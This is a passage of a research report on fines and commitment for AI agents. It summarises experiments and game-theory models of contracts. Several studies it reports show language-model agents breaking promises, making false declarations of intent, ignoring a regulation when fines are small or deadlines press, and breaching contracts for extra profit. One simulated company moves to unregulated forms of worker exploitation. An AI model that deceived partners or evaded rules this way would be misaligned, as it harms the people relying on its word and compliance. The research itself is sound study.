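Experiments in which models make their own promises give mixed results. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) ran one-off prisoner's dilemmas with 1,152 human participants, many of whom exchanged messages with an AI agent before choosing. The agents often agreed to cooperate, and there was no penalty for breaking the agreement. Agents instructed to be cooperative never broke one. Agents instructed to be fair, with slightly more weight on their own interest, broke 9.6%, and agents instructed to be selfish broke 71.7%. The choice of model can matter about as much as the instructions, as it did for the promised payments in the board game of Wyse and colleagues.

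The kind of promise matters as well. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), twenty agents run by GPT-5-mini competed for resources over up to forty turns. Each agent could declare whom, if anyone, it would attack in the next turn. These declarations turned out false 44% of the time when the prompt said nothing about lying, and 65% of the time when it allowed lying. In most of the false ones, the agent announced an attack and then attacked no one or a different target. Some of these agents may have honestly changed their plans, since they declared them a turn ahead.

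Only 0.4% to 2% of declarations were promises of peace that the agent then broke by attacking. The share of peace promises broken must be higher, since many declarations were threats. Even so, the result contrasts sharply with the diner's dilemma, where GPT-5-mini broke every promise to order the cheap dish. One difference is that the victim of an attack could strike back in a later turn, while the diners never met again.

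### Fines below, at and above the gain

An experiment has to vary the penalty to test whether behaviour changes at the threshold. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) did this with twelve models acting as a company's purchasing assistant. An employee asks which of five vendors should supply toner. The cheapest vendor with an environmental certificate charges $5,200, and the cheapest without one charges $2,800. A note from the legal department mentions a state regulation that favours certified vendors.

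The calculation here is the same as for a commitment, although the agent has promised nothing and its employer would pay the fine. Ignoring the regulation saves $2,400, so g = 2,400, or slightly more because the uncertified vendors also deliver faster and have better reviews.

The note mentioned either no fine or one of three combinations: a $2,400 fine with an audit "unlikely but possible", a $4,800 fine with an audit "possible", or a $7,200 fine with an audit "likely". Okamoto and colleagues treat these as expected fines of about $480, $2,400 and $5,760. They also varied whether the note said that the regulation *requires* certified vendors, only that the state *has enacted* a regulation, or that following it is *not mandatory*. The table gives the share of recommendations that went to a certified vendor, averaged over the twelve models.

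| Expected fine | Prediction of the threshold | "Requires" | "Has enacted" | "Not mandatory" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 0% | 98% | 70% | 15% |
| $480 | 0% | 84% | 45% | 34% |
| $2,400 | Anything | 95% | 84% | 56% |
| $5,760 | 100% | 99% | 92% | 73% |

Once the note mentions a fine, compliance rises with the expected fine under all three wordings, as deterrence theory predicts. The levels of compliance fit the theory much less well. A rule that "requires" certified vendors gets 84% compliance with a fine worth a fifth of the gain, while a rule that is "not mandatory" gets only 73% with a fine worth more than twice the gain. A command with no stated penalty can also raise compliance more than any of the fines (first row). Models chose a certified vendor in at most 8% of trials when the prompt contained no regulation, and in 98% when it said "requires" without stating a penalty.

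Whether a model weighs the fine can depend on how the regulation is worded. Qwen 3.5 Flash always complied, whatever the fine, when told that the regulation "requires" certified vendors. When told that compliance was "not mandatory", it complied in 0%, 32%, 100% and 100% of trials across the four rows, close to what the threshold predicts. Under that wording, Gemini 3 Flash complied in less than 20% of trials even with the largest fine. Each figure is based on at most 25 trials, so differences of about ten points between them mean little.

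The models rarely overlooked the rule. Across all the experiments of Okamoto and colleagues, 96% of the 6,743 violations came with reasoning that mentioned the regulation, the audit or the fine. Half of Shi and colleagues' traces contained no comparable mention, but this result shows that such omissions are not a general habit of language models. Models may have less to discuss when an announcement has no consequences than when they face a fine.

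### The daycare fine

Introducing a small fine lowers compliance in two columns of the table, from 98% to 84% and from 70% to 45%. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported the same pattern in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), where more parents collected their children late after daycare centres introduced a fine for lateness. The usual explanation is that parents had regarded punctuality as an obligation and came to regard the fine as the price of extra time.

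Okamoto and colleagues conclude that AI agents show the same effect. The clearest case is Gemini 3 Flash. Under a regulation that "requires" certified vendors, it complied in every trial when the note mentioned no fine, in 34% of trials with the small fine, and in every trial with the large one. But five of the twelve models complied every time under this wording, with or without the small fine.

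A fine can also lower compliance without changing how an agent thinks about obligations. When the note mentions no fine, a model may still assume that breaking a state regulation could cost its employer far more than $2,400. Learning that audits are unlikely and the fine is small would then reduce the penalty it expects, and an agent that follows the threshold exactly would start to violate the rule. The third column fits this explanation. There the rule is "not mandatory", so a model has no reason to expect a penalty until the note names one, and the small fine raised compliance from 15% to 34%. This result also fits the daycare explanation, because a rule that isn't mandatory creates no obligation for a price to replace.

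Okamoto and colleagues tried to find out whether the model treats a fine as a price or a punishment by changing one word in the note. With the medium fine, Gemini 3 Flash complied in 64% of trials when the note used the word "fine" and in 28% when it used "charge". But compliance was 60% with "surcharge", which sounds no less commercial than "charge", and only 48% with "penalty". The word affected compliance, but not in the consistent way the price explanation would suggest.

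Okamoto and colleagues recommend that a platform that can impose only small fines leave the amount out of the instructions given to models such as Gemini 3 Flash. This advice is the same under both explanations. It helps only as long as the agents do not learn the amount another way, and agents that trade on the platform regularly would soon see what a breach costs.

### Colleagues, directors and deadlines

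Social information can outweigh the official penalty. In these tests the regulation had the neutral wording ("has enacted"). With the small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied in 8% of trials. When the employee added that another office had just paid a fine for the same thing, it complied in 92%. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance rose from 12% to 80%. An agent might comply more because the message raised its estimate of qF, since the message shows that audits happen and mentions a fine of $4,800, twice the amount in the legal note. A higher estimate of qF explains the effect of public opinion less easily. When the prompt mentioned criticism from local community groups and no fine, compliance averaged 94%, against 69% for the regulation alone.

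Orders from inside the company, by contrast, lowered compliance. One version of the prompt included a board policy that made low costs the top priority. The policy applied the threshold rule, telling staff to count fines as a cost but not to let them override a saving if the expected fine was below the extra price of complying. Under this rule, the certified vendor is the better choice with a $7,200 fine and a "likely" audit, because the uncertified vendor would be expected to cost more if the chance of an audit is above one in three. Yet compliance averaged only 29%, compared with 92% without the policy. The models seem to have followed the policy's emphasis on cutting costs rather than its arithmetic. A manager's permission to use any vendor had a smaller effect, leaving compliance at 54%.

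Deadlines reduced compliance even further. When the employee wrote that the order was urgent and that the certified vendors' seven or eight days were too long, no model complied in more than 9% of trials with the small fine. Okamoto and colleagues treat this as a weakness that all twelve models share. The result also illustrates how hard g is to measure, because a company that needs toner this week gains more from the uncertified vendor than the $2,400 it saves. A fine set to match the price difference is then too small.

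### Models that play offenders

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*, varied the severity of punishment over a wider range but asked a different question. They had a model play 10,000 invented people, with ages, incomes and other traits drawn from national statistics, in three situations that could lead to a crime: a luxury handbag in a shop window, a provocation in a bar, and an offer of money for sex. The prompt described the likely punishment at one of six levels. For theft, the levels ranged from no legal consequences, through a warning or small fine, to more than seven years in prison.

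Simulated crime fell as the punishment became more severe. It reached zero in all three situations at the fourth of the six severity levels, which for theft means one to two years in prison.

When the prompt did not mention punishment, the simulated theft rate for one rich country was 1.16%, close to the recorded 1.35%. When the prompt stated that there would be no legal consequences, crime rose sharply. The model evidently did not act as if theft would go unpunished just because the prompt left punishment out. This bears on the daycare effect because it supports the idea that naming a small fine can make a model act as if the penalty were lower.

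Still, this is weaker evidence about AI agents than the purchasing experiment. The prompt called the model "a character simulation system" and asked for the most likely behaviour of the person described. A correct answer shows that the model can predict how people respond to punishment, but not how it would act if it were itself buying supplies or trading for an owner. The predictions are also sometimes unreliable. Given the same kind of profiles, a second model, LLaMA3.3-70B, predicted that 36% of people in one country would commit the assault, where the recorded rate was 0.01%.

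A smaller simulation in the same work comes closer to testing an agent with its own goal. One model ran a company and was instructed to maximise profit, while other models played its workers and the legal system. When new laws raised the fines for one way of exploiting the workers, the company switched to other ways that no law yet covered. A fine that exceeds the gain from one kind of breach may therefore lead an agent to switch to another kind instead of stopping.

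### The fine has not yet moved in small steps

None of these experiments varies a fine in small steps from below the gain from breaking a commitment to above it. Shi and colleagues' games have no fine. The simulated offenders faced punishments described in words, and nobody had put a value on their gains. Okamoto and colleagues come closest, with one expected fine below the gain, one about equal to it and one above. But their fines and audit chances rise together, so the results don't separate the effect of the fine's size from the effect of the likelihood of getting caught. The models were also given that likelihood only in words, so the expected fines depend on how the researchers converted those words into numbers.

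The supplier deal would allow a more direct test, in which two models negotiate the deal and make their own promises. Every breach would bring a fine, which would rise from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, while the gain from breach stayed at 1. Agents that weigh only money would start keeping their promises at a fine of 1. If models also give some weight to their word, they would start at a lower fine. If they treat a small fine as the price of breaking a promise, they would keep fewer promises at 0.1 than at 0. Repeating the test with twice the fine and half the chance of detection would show whether only the expected fine, qF, matters to them, as Becker's theory assumes.

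## When a moderate penalty does better than a high one

In the running example, a penalty that matches the gain from breach secures cooperation, and raising it further does no harm, but in other situations a higher penalty can do harm. If partners encourage each other by promising effort, a very high penalty can stop both from promising anything. If agents sign a contract before they know what else they will be offered, a very high penalty can hold them to a deal that both would be better off leaving.

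### Promising effort to a partner

Heller and Sturrock (2020), in *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, study two partners in a joint project, such as coauthors. Both first promise a level of effort between 0 and 1, at the same time. Each sees the other's promise, and then both choose how much effort to make, again at the same time. A partner that makes effort x while the other makes effort y earns

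xy − cx²/2,

where c, a number between 1 and 2, sets how costly effort is. Because the efforts are multiplied, each partner's work is worth more when the other works harder.

When c = 1.2, each partner earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if both make full effort, which is the most they can both get. But the most profitable response to a partner's effort y is y/1.2, or about 83% of it. Each partner wants to work a little less than the other, so without penalties the only equilibrium is for neither to work.

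Heller and Sturrock add a penalty for breaking a promise. A partner that promised s and makes effort x loses λ(s − x)²/2, where λ is its *reneging aversion*. They have guilt in mind, but a fine that grows with the square of the shortfall would have the same effect on behaviour. Each partner knows the other's λ. The most profitable effort is now

x = (y + λs)/(c + λ),

which lies between y/c, the best effort without a penalty, and the promise s. The larger λ is, the closer effort comes to the promise.

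A promise also affects the other partner's effort. If λ = 2 for both, solving the two equations together shows that each partner's effort is about 0.69 times its own promise plus 0.22 times the other's. A partner that promises 0.1 more will therefore work about 0.07 harder, and the other will respond by working about 0.02 harder. This response is the only reason to promise anything, and it requires that the promising partner's λ be high enough to make the promise credible and the other's λ be low enough to let it adjust its effort.

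The table applies Heller and Sturrock's formulas to c = 1.2, with the same λ for both partners. Earnings are before the penalty.

| λ | Best promise, relative to the other's | Effort of each | Earnings of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34% lower | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5% higher | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 18% higher | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| 2.4 | 0.1% higher | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 3% lower | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 13% lower | 0 | 0 |

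Both partners end up promising the maximum of 1 if each wants to promise more than the other, and nothing if each wants to promise less. At very high λ, a promise is practically the same as effort, so the partners are playing the original game one stage earlier. Each then wants to promise about 83% of what the other promises, just as each wanted to work 83% as hard as the other when there was no penalty.

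(Between the two extremes, promising nothing is still an equilibrium. Heller and Sturrock rule it out because it is fragile: if there were any chance of one partner promising something by mistake, the other would want to promise more.)

The highest λ at which both partners promise full effort is

λ⁺ = (1 + 2c − 2c² + √(5 − 4c)) / (2(c − 1)),

or about 2.42 for c = 1.2. Each partner then makes an effort of 0.92 and earns 0.34. Heller and Sturrock call this outcome "second-best". It is the best equilibrium that any common level of λ can produce, but it falls short of the 0.4 that full effort would bring. The shortfall of 0.08 also incurs a penalty of about 0.007. As c approaches 1, the second-best outcome approaches full effort. But if c is 1.25 or more, no common level of λ gets the partners to work, so the result covers only projects in which shirking is barely profitable to begin with.

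### Why selection favours the middle

Suppose that owners choose their agents' λ and copy whichever agents earn the most. In a population where every agent has λ = 1, each earns 0.278. A newcomer with λ = 1.5 earns 0.285, because its firmer promise leads its partners to work more. Those partners gain even more, earning 0.306, but few agents meet a newcomer while newcomers are rare. Newcomers with still higher λ can then do better in turn, until the population reaches λ⁺.

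Higher aversion no longer benefits an agent beyond λ⁺. An agent with λ = 3 in a population where the others have λ = 2.42 earns nothing, because neither it nor its partners promise any effort. A population in which every agent has λ = 10 also earns nothing, and a newcomer with λ = 0.1 can exploit its rigidity. The newcomer's partner knows that the newcomer will adapt to whatever it does, so it promises full effort and nearly delivers it, while the newcomer works less and earns 0.39. Heller and Sturrock prove that a population at λ⁺ is stable and that, for c below 1.24, it is the only stable population with a single level of λ.

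The argument depends on agents seeing each other's λ, because a firm promise cannot encourage a partner that does not know the promise is firm. An owner could train an agent to dislike breaking promises, but the training would not influence other agents unless they could verify it.

Heller and Sturrock also consider a flat charge for any broken promise, however small the breach, which is closer to the fines in the supplier deal. They show that an intermediate charge can support full effort by both partners. With c = 1.2, a partner that promised full effort gains at most 1/60 (about 0.017) by shirking when the other works fully, so a charge of that size is enough. If one partner promised slightly less than full effort, the other would gain more than 1/60 by breaking its own promise and cooperation would collapse, so neither has a reason to promise less. But a charge above 0.6 exceeds anything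 a partner could gain by breaking a promise, so both would always keep their word and would therefore promise no effort.

### Paying to leave a contract

Sandholm and Lesser (1996), in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, had a different reason for keeping penalties moderate. They were designing contracts for software agents. Such contracts were usually impossible to break at the time, so an agent that signed one could not take a better offer that arrived the next day. A contract could in principle list every event that would change its terms, but there may be too many to list, and an agent may lie about events that only it can observe.

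In a *leveled commitment contract*, either party can instead leave at any time by paying the other a penalty set in advance. The party that leaves does not have to give a reason, so nobody has to verify one. Unlike the breaches discussed so far, leaving is open and permitted, and the penalty is meant as the price of leaving.

In an example from *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001), a client needs a task done and a provider can do it. Each expects an offer from somebody else. The client's outside offer is equally likely to be any price from 0 to 100, so without a contract it expects to pay 50. The provider's is equally likely to be any price from 0 to 110, so it expects to earn 55. The two cannot agree on a binding contract, because the provider would refuse any price below 55 and the client any price above 50.

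Suppose the client and provider agree on a price of 52.5, with a penalty of 26.25 if the client leaves and 30 if the provider leaves. Each then sees only its own outside offer, and both announce at the same time whether they are leaving. Anyone who leaves pays their penalty, even if the other side leaves too.

| | Client pays on average | Provider earns on average | Provider's earnings minus client's payment |
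|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| Binding contract at 52.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 0 |
| Leveled commitment contract | 44.94 | 59.81 | 14.87 |

The moderate-penalty contract protects each party against a bad outside offer but still lets it take a very good one. If one party leaves, the other receives the penalty and can take its own outside offer. The binding contract also protects both parties, but it forces the provider to work for 52.5 even when someone else would pay 110.

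A binding contract is the same as a leveled commitment contract with penalties so high that nobody leaves, so the best leveled contract can never be worse than the best binding one. Sandholm and Lesser prove that, under certain conditions, for any binding contract some leveled contract makes both parties better off. This is true, for example, if there is some chance that the client's outside offer will be lower than the provider's expected outside offer, and the provider's offers have an upper limit. In the proof, only the client can leave, and the client's penalty is high enough to more than compensate the provider.

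### Waiting for the other to leave

If the client were certain that the provider would stay, it would leave for any outside offer below 52.5 − 26.25 = 26.25. In equilibrium, it leaves only for an offer below 20.50, because the provider has about an 18% chance of leaving. If the provider leaves and the client has stayed, the client can take its outside offer, pays no penalty and collects 30. The provider reasons in the same way. It would leave for any offer above 82.50 if it were sure that the client would stay, but in equilibrium it leaves only for one above 90.24. Sandholm and Lesser call this *strategic breach*.

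Waiting can keep both parties in a contract that neither wants. Suppose the client has an offer of 23 and the provider one of 85. If the client left, it would pay 23 + 26.25 = 49.25 instead of 52.5, and the provider would get 85 + 26.25 = 111.25 instead of 52.5. The provider would also gain by leaving, getting 85 − 30 = 55 instead of 52.5. But neither offer is good enough to make its recipient leave first, so both stay. If the contract always ended when the provider's outside offer exceeded the client's, the last figure in the table would be about 20 instead of 14.87.

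The procedure for leaving affects how much the parties wait for each other to leave. If they decide in turn, the last to decide has no reason to wait, because it already knows whether the other has left. The first is even more reluctant to leave than it would be if they decided simultaneously. But Sandholm and Zhou (1999), in *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts*, found that the procedures give the same total payoff if the price and penalties are optimised for each and the agents care only about average earnings. Sandholm and Lesser favour deciding in turn because the outcome is easier to predict. For simultaneous decisions without a trusted third party, they suggest that agents exchange encrypted decisions first and the keys afterwards, so that neither sees the other's decision before making its own.

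### How high the price of leaving should be

If the price is 52.5 and only the provider ever leaves, its penalty must be between 2.5 and about 34 for both agents to accept the contract. Below 2.5, the client gets too little compensation to accept a price above the 50 it expects to pay elsewhere. Above about 34, the provider can leave so rarely that it would do better to wait for an outside offer. If only the client ever leaves, the range is 2.5 to about 30.

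These calculations cover one contract between two agents that foresee each other's behaviour. *Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents* (Andersson and Sandholm, 2001) reports simulations of longer sequences of contracts. Some agents looked ahead, while others were myopic and considered only immediate gains. Low penalties above zero worked best in every setting, though the level of the penalty made less difference for agents that looked ahead. Andersson and Sandholm were surprised that, at low penalties, self-interested myopic agents reached high total welfare faster than myopic agents that were trying to maximise it. This may be because a self-interested agent will leave a mediocre deal even when this immediately hurts the others, which frees agents to form better matches later.

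In these simulations, as in Sandholm and Lesser's model, leaving a contract can increase total welfare, so the finding that low penalties work best does not apply to all promises. Even in these simulations, a low penalty did better than none.

In *Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty*, An and Lesser (2011) asked who should set the penalty. They simulated markets with 2 to 20 clients and an equal number of providers. Clients could do their own tasks at a cost of 50 to 100 or hire a provider, whose cost was between 0 and 50. Randomly chosen pairs met one at a time, and the client proposed a price. In some runs the client also proposed the penalty, and in others the penalty was fixed in advance. The table shows the agents' total costs divided by the lowest possible total, so lower numbers are better.

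| Penalty for leaving | Myopic agents | Agents that look ahead | Random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by the client | 2.16 | 3.11 | 2.78 |
| 0 | 3.84 | 3.84 | 3.78 |
| 10 | 2.62 | 3.57 | 3.25 |
| 20 | 2.53 | 3.57 | 3.26 |
| 40 | 2.65 | 3.63 | 3.36 |
| 10% of the price | 3.36 | 3.57 | 3.52 |
| 30% of the price | 2.54 | 3.55 | 3.17 |

Negotiated penalties did best with all three kinds of agents. Among the fixed amounts, a moderate penalty of 10 or 20 did slightly better than 40 and much better than 0. With no penalty, agents left contracts four times as often as with a penalty of 10.

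The myopic agents hardly negotiated their penalties. The client used a formula that set a higher penalty when the price was lower. A client that could do the task itself for 80 would attach a penalty of 37.5 to an offer of 20, and one of 12.5 to an offer of 60. A myopic provider without a contract ignored the penalty and accepted any price that covered its cost. The lower costs in the "negotiated" column therefore support fitting the penalty to each deal, which a platform could also do. The agents that looked ahead came closer to real negotiation, because the clients searched for the best combination of price and penalty, and the providers considered the penalty when deciding whether to accept.

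### Can language models play these games?

Heller and Sturrock's partners, and Sandholm and Lesser's clients and providers, choose their first move by working out what will follow from it. Some current language models can do this in a simple contract game. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play a seller and a buyer. The seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product, which raises its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000 but doesn't raise its value to anyone else. If the buyer names the price afterwards, it can offer almost nothing, so a seller that looks ahead does not adapt the product.

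Giving the buyer an option to purchase at $15,000 solves the problem if the buyer has no other way to get the product. The sellers adapted the product in all 288 games with this strict option, but in none of the 288 games where the buyer could drop the option for free and make its own offer. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, by contrast, 67% of human pairs made the investment with the droppable option, compared with 42% without any contract. Theory therefore predicted the models' choices better than people's, and a contract term that reassures people may have no effect on agents like these.

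Models do less well when the future is uncertain. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models negotiated a supply contract and then carried it out while prices changed and goods spoiled or went missing. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings agreed on contracts that benefited both sides. The models also did not add clauses for unexpected events unless the prompt told them to. A right to leave for a fee might help them, since they would not have to foresee what could go wrong.

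It would not fix the other problem that Sajja and colleagues found. Depending on the model and setting, agents broke their contract with a cooperative partner in 16% to 90% of episodes. They still did so when contracts were made easier to fulfil, so many of these breaches were attempts to make extra profit rather than responses to bad luck. Instructions or incentives against breaches reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents also earned considerably less.

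### Why the supplier deal still needs a penalty of 1

A penalty of 0.2 is too small to prevent cheating in the supplier deal, despite the two arguments for moderation. In Heller and Sturrock's model, partners cooperate because each works harder when the other does. In the supplier deal, an agent gains 1 by cheating whether the other agent works or cheats, so one agent's firm promise gives the other no extra reason to work. If the expected penalty is below 1, both still cheat.

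The case for letting agents leave also fails in the supplier deal, because cheating there creates no value. The cheat gains 1 and the victim loses 2. A client that leaves a leveled commitment contract leaves before the work is done, so the provider is free to work for somebody else. A supplier agent that cheats hands over invented entries after the other agent has already paid for its half of the vetting. A payment of 0.2 leaves the victim with 0.2 instead of 2. An agent also has no reason to wait for the other to cheat first, since an honest agent facing a cheat gets at most 0.2 but would get about 1 by cheating too.

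A moderate penalty can do better than a high one if the cost of the work can change. Suppose the database fees for vetting half the list occasionally rise from 3 to 8. That half is worth only 2 to each owner, or 4 in total, so vetting it at the higher fee would waste 4. The agent's gain from breach is then 8 − 2 = 6 instead of the usual 1. If it can openly cancel before the other agent starts relying on its half, any penalty between 1 and 6 leads it to do the work when fees are normal and cancel when they are high. A penalty of 2, paid to the other owner, would also fully compensate that owner for the missing half. A penalty of 10 would make the agent do the wasteful work, while a penalty of 0.2 is less than the usual gain from breach, so the agent would break its promise even when fees are normal.

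## Dividing an agreement into small steps so that a small fine suffices

If agents divide their agreement into small enough steps, a fine far below the gain from breaking the whole agreement can protect it. Without these steps, a single fine of 1.5 cannot protect an agreement on ten supplier lists, because an agent can cheat on all ten before it pays anything.

### Fining whoever departs first

This idea comes from Abreu and Matsushima's *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* (1992). They consider a planner who wants the outcome to depend on the agents' preferences but does not know those preferences. They prove that, with three or more agents and under very weak conditions, the planner can design a game in which iterated dominance leads to the intended outcome, except with an arbitrarily small probability.

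In a two-agent example of how the fine works, each agent has promised to deliver half of a data set in a platform's open format. If both do, each earns 5. A rival would pay each agent 10 if both delivered in its closed format instead. Halves in different formats don't fit together and earn nothing.

This is a coordination game, so an agent that breaks its promise alone loses 5. But an agent that expects the other to use the closed format gains 10 by using it too. If the platform can fine each agent only 0.6, both can break the whole agreement and still gain 9.4 each.

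The platform now divides the data into K = 20 parts. Each agent submits a list of which format it will use for each part, without seeing the other's list. A part earns each agent 0.25 if both use the open format, 0.5 if both use the closed one, and nothing if the formats differ. The agent whose list switches to the closed format first pays a single fine of 0.6, and if both switch at the same part, each pays that fine once.

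Iterated dominance now removes the closed format one part at a time:

1. Take any list that starts with the closed format, and change only its first part to open. If the other list also starts closed, the change loses 0.5 but avoids the fine of 0.6, because the other agent is now the first to depart. If the other list starts open, the change earns 0.25 and cannot increase the fine. Either way the changed list does better, so no sensible agent starts with the closed format.
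2. Each agent now knows that the other's list starts open. The earliest possible departure is therefore in part 2, and the same comparison rules out the closed format there.
3. Part 3 follows in the same way, but only if each agent knows that the other has worked through the second round. Part 4 requires each to know that the other knows this, and so on.
4. By round 20, only the last part is undecided. Using the open format there is better by 0.1 if the other agent uses the closed one, and by 0.85 if it doesn't.

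Both agents submit twenty open parts, earn 5 each and pay no fine. In general, the fine only has to exceed the gain from breaking the whole agreement divided by the number of parts. A fine of 0.6 would require 17 parts, and a fine of 0.2 would require 51.

The same mechanism fails in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the agents divide ten supplier lists into twenty half-lists and decide in advance what to do with each. An agent that cheats on all twenty against a partner that always cooperates gains 10 and pays only one fine of 0.6. In the data example, nobody gains by departing alone, so the fine only has to deter the agents from departing together. To protect the supplier deal, the agents must take the steps one after another, so that each can react when the other cheats.

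### One fine for a hundred lists

*Small Verifiability in Long-Term Relationships* (Matsushima, 2000) studies players who repeat the same game a known number of times and see everything the others do. At the start, they sign a contract that sets payments between them based on the whole history of play, and they cannot renegotiate it. A court can verify that history only at the end and only with a small probability, and each player's liability is limited. In this report's notation, q is the probability of verification and F is the largest fine a player can pay.

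The contract supports a plan called a *trigger strategy*. Both agents cooperate as long as neither has departed from the plan. After any departure, both defect in every remaining round. If the court can verify the history, the agent that departed last pays F to the other. If both made their last departure in the same round, the payments cancel. Because the plan requires defection after the first departure, an agent owes nothing for defecting then, but cooperating counts as a departure.

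Matsushima's first theorem establishes that if the expected fine qF is large enough, following the plan is the only behaviour that survives iterated dominance with backward reasoning. The simplest sufficient condition is that qF exceeds the largest difference between any two payoffs in a single round, which is 3 in the running example. For this game, the proof works whenever qF exceeds 1, the gain from a single breach.

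Suppose the two agents agree on 100 supplier lists, the court can verify the history with probability 0.1, and the fine is 12. The expected fine is then 1.2. Each agent earns 200 if both always cooperate and 100 if both always cheat.

The proof starts with list 100. If nobody has cheated so far, cheating gains an agent 1. If the other agent cooperates, the cheater expects to pay 1.2. If the other agent also cheats, the payments cancel, but the agent would have expected to receive 1.2 by cooperating. In both cases, cheating leaves the agent 0.2 worse off than cooperating. If somebody has cheated before, cheating still gains 1 and cannot make the agent worse off under the contract, so both cheat.

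On list 99, both agents can foresee this. An agent that cheats first gains 1 but then loses 1 on list 100 because cooperation has ended, and it expects to pay 1.2 as the last to depart. The same reasoning applies to every earlier list. The table shows an agent's total gain from cheating when nobody has cheated before.

| List | Later cooperation lost | Total gain if the other agent cooperates | Total gain if the other agent also cheats |
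|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 99 | 1 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| 98 | 2 | −2.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 99 | −99.2 | −0.2 |

If both agents cheat on the same list, cooperation ends whatever either one does, so the last column is the same in every row. If either agent has already cheated, nothing they do on the current list changes what they will do later, and cheating remains the better choice. If we apply this reasoning from list 100 back to list 1, we find that both agents cooperate on every list.

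Without a fine, the agents would cheat on the last list and, expecting this, on every earlier one too. The fine removes the temptation to cheat on the last list, so losing later cooperation becomes a credible threat on all the earlier ones. It also makes cooperating the better choice for an agent that expects the other to cheat on the current list, so there is no equilibrium in which both cheat from the start.

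The expected fine of 1.2 is small compared with the 100 that each agent gains from cooperating over the whole agreement. However, if the court could verify the history only one time in a hundred, the fine would have to exceed 100, which is more than either agent gains from cooperating. The required fine does not depend on the number of lists, so it would be no larger for an agreement of 10,000 lists.

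Fining the last agent to depart from the plan instead of the first makes no difference here, because the prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, mutual cheating. It matters in games with several equilibria. If the contract fined only the first to depart, the first breach would determine who pays, and the players might then move to an equilibrium that favors the player who cheated. If the contract fines the last to depart, a player who leaves the plan after a breach still risks being fined.

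### What this does for the supplier deal

A fine of 0.2 is too small to secure the supplier deal if the agents exchange their halves of the list all at once. But they could divide the work into six batches, exchange each batch as soon as it is ready, and stop at the first invented entry. Cheating on one batch would gain only 1/6, or about 0.17. If the platform always establishes that a breach occurred, a single fine of 0.2 would be enough to deter cheating.

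Dividing the deal works only if each agent can check a batch before starting the next. Matsushima assumes that the players see each other's actions perfectly, even though the court rarely can. If invented entries look like vetted ones until the deal is over, a dishonest agent can invent all six batches, gain 1 and pay 0.2. Dividing the deal also fails if every exchange has a substantial fixed cost, or if most of the value arrives with the last batch.

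The ban on renegotiation also matters because, after a breach on list 3, both agents would earn more by replacing the contract with a new one than by cheating on the remaining 97 lists. If they can do that, the loss of later cooperation no longer deters the breach. Matsushima leaves renegotiation for future work, along with the case where players see each other's actions imperfectly.

### A fine below the gain from one breach

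Matsushima's second theorem covers expected fines that are tiny even compared with the gain from a single breach. The players cooperate fully for most of the agreement, but in a final phase they do so little for each other that the small fine is enough to enforce it. If one player started the cheating before this phase, the players do even less in it, and if all of them started it together, they do nothing.

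For two players, the theorem requires two intermediate levels of cooperation, each giving both players a higher payoff than mutual defection and a lower one than full cooperation. With the small fine added, each level must also be the only equilibrium of its round. The prisoner's dilemma does not meet these conditions because it has only two actions, and none of its outcomes gives both players a payoff between 1 and 2. An agent facing an expected fine of 0.2 would cheat on the last list. Expecting this, agents would cheat on the earlier lists too.

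The supplier deal does meet them if agents can vet part of their half. An agent that vets a share s while the other vets a share t earns 1 − s + 2t. Apart from the constant 1, this is the same payoff function that Matsushima uses to illustrate the theorem. With 100 lists and an expected fine of 0.2, the contract could look like this:

| What happened on lists 1 to 79 | Share vetted on lists 80 to 100 | Earnings per list in that phase |
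|---|---|---|
| Nobody cheated | 10% | 1.10 |
| One agent cheated first | 5% | 1.05 |
| Both started cheating on the same list | 0% | 1.00 |

In the final phase, an agent saves at most 0.1 on a list by doing less than agreed, which is below the expected fine. Before that phase, breaches bring no fine. An agent that starts cheating then gains 1 but loses 0.05 on each of the last 21 lists, or 1.05 in total. It also loses the cooperation on any lists left before the final phase. If both agents follow the contract, each earns 79 × 2 + 21 × 1.10 = 181.1, compared with 200 for full cooperation. Over 1,000 lists, the final phase would still take only 21 lists, and the agents would earn about 99% of the maximum.

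A smaller fine requires a longer final phase. The contract is also fragile in practice. On list 79, the agents have a reason to cooperate only because they will later vet 10% of their entries instead of 5%, which outweighs the gain from cheating by just 0.05. An agent that misjudges what the other will do in the final phase may well cheat. The theorem also fails if the single-round game has a second equilibrium in which every player would strictly lose by changing its action, because a tiny fine cannot remove that equilibrium.

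### Do people reason that far?

These results assume that agents work through every round of iterated dominance and trust each other to do the same. Glazer and Rosenthal (1992) doubted this in *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms*. In their game, which is like the data example above, two players can earn twice as much by both making the choice that the planner wants to prevent. They suspected that players would make this obvious choice and ignore the long argument against it.

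Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal*, replied that decision theory accepts this kind of step-by-step reasoning. They added that their players choose simultaneously, which avoids a well-known paradox of games with successive moves. In such games, a player may see another do something no rational player would do, and must then decide whether to keep treating that player as rational. Matsushima's later contracts face this problem. An agent that has just seen the other agent cheat on list 3, against that agent's own interest, must still expect it to reason correctly on the remaining 97 lists.

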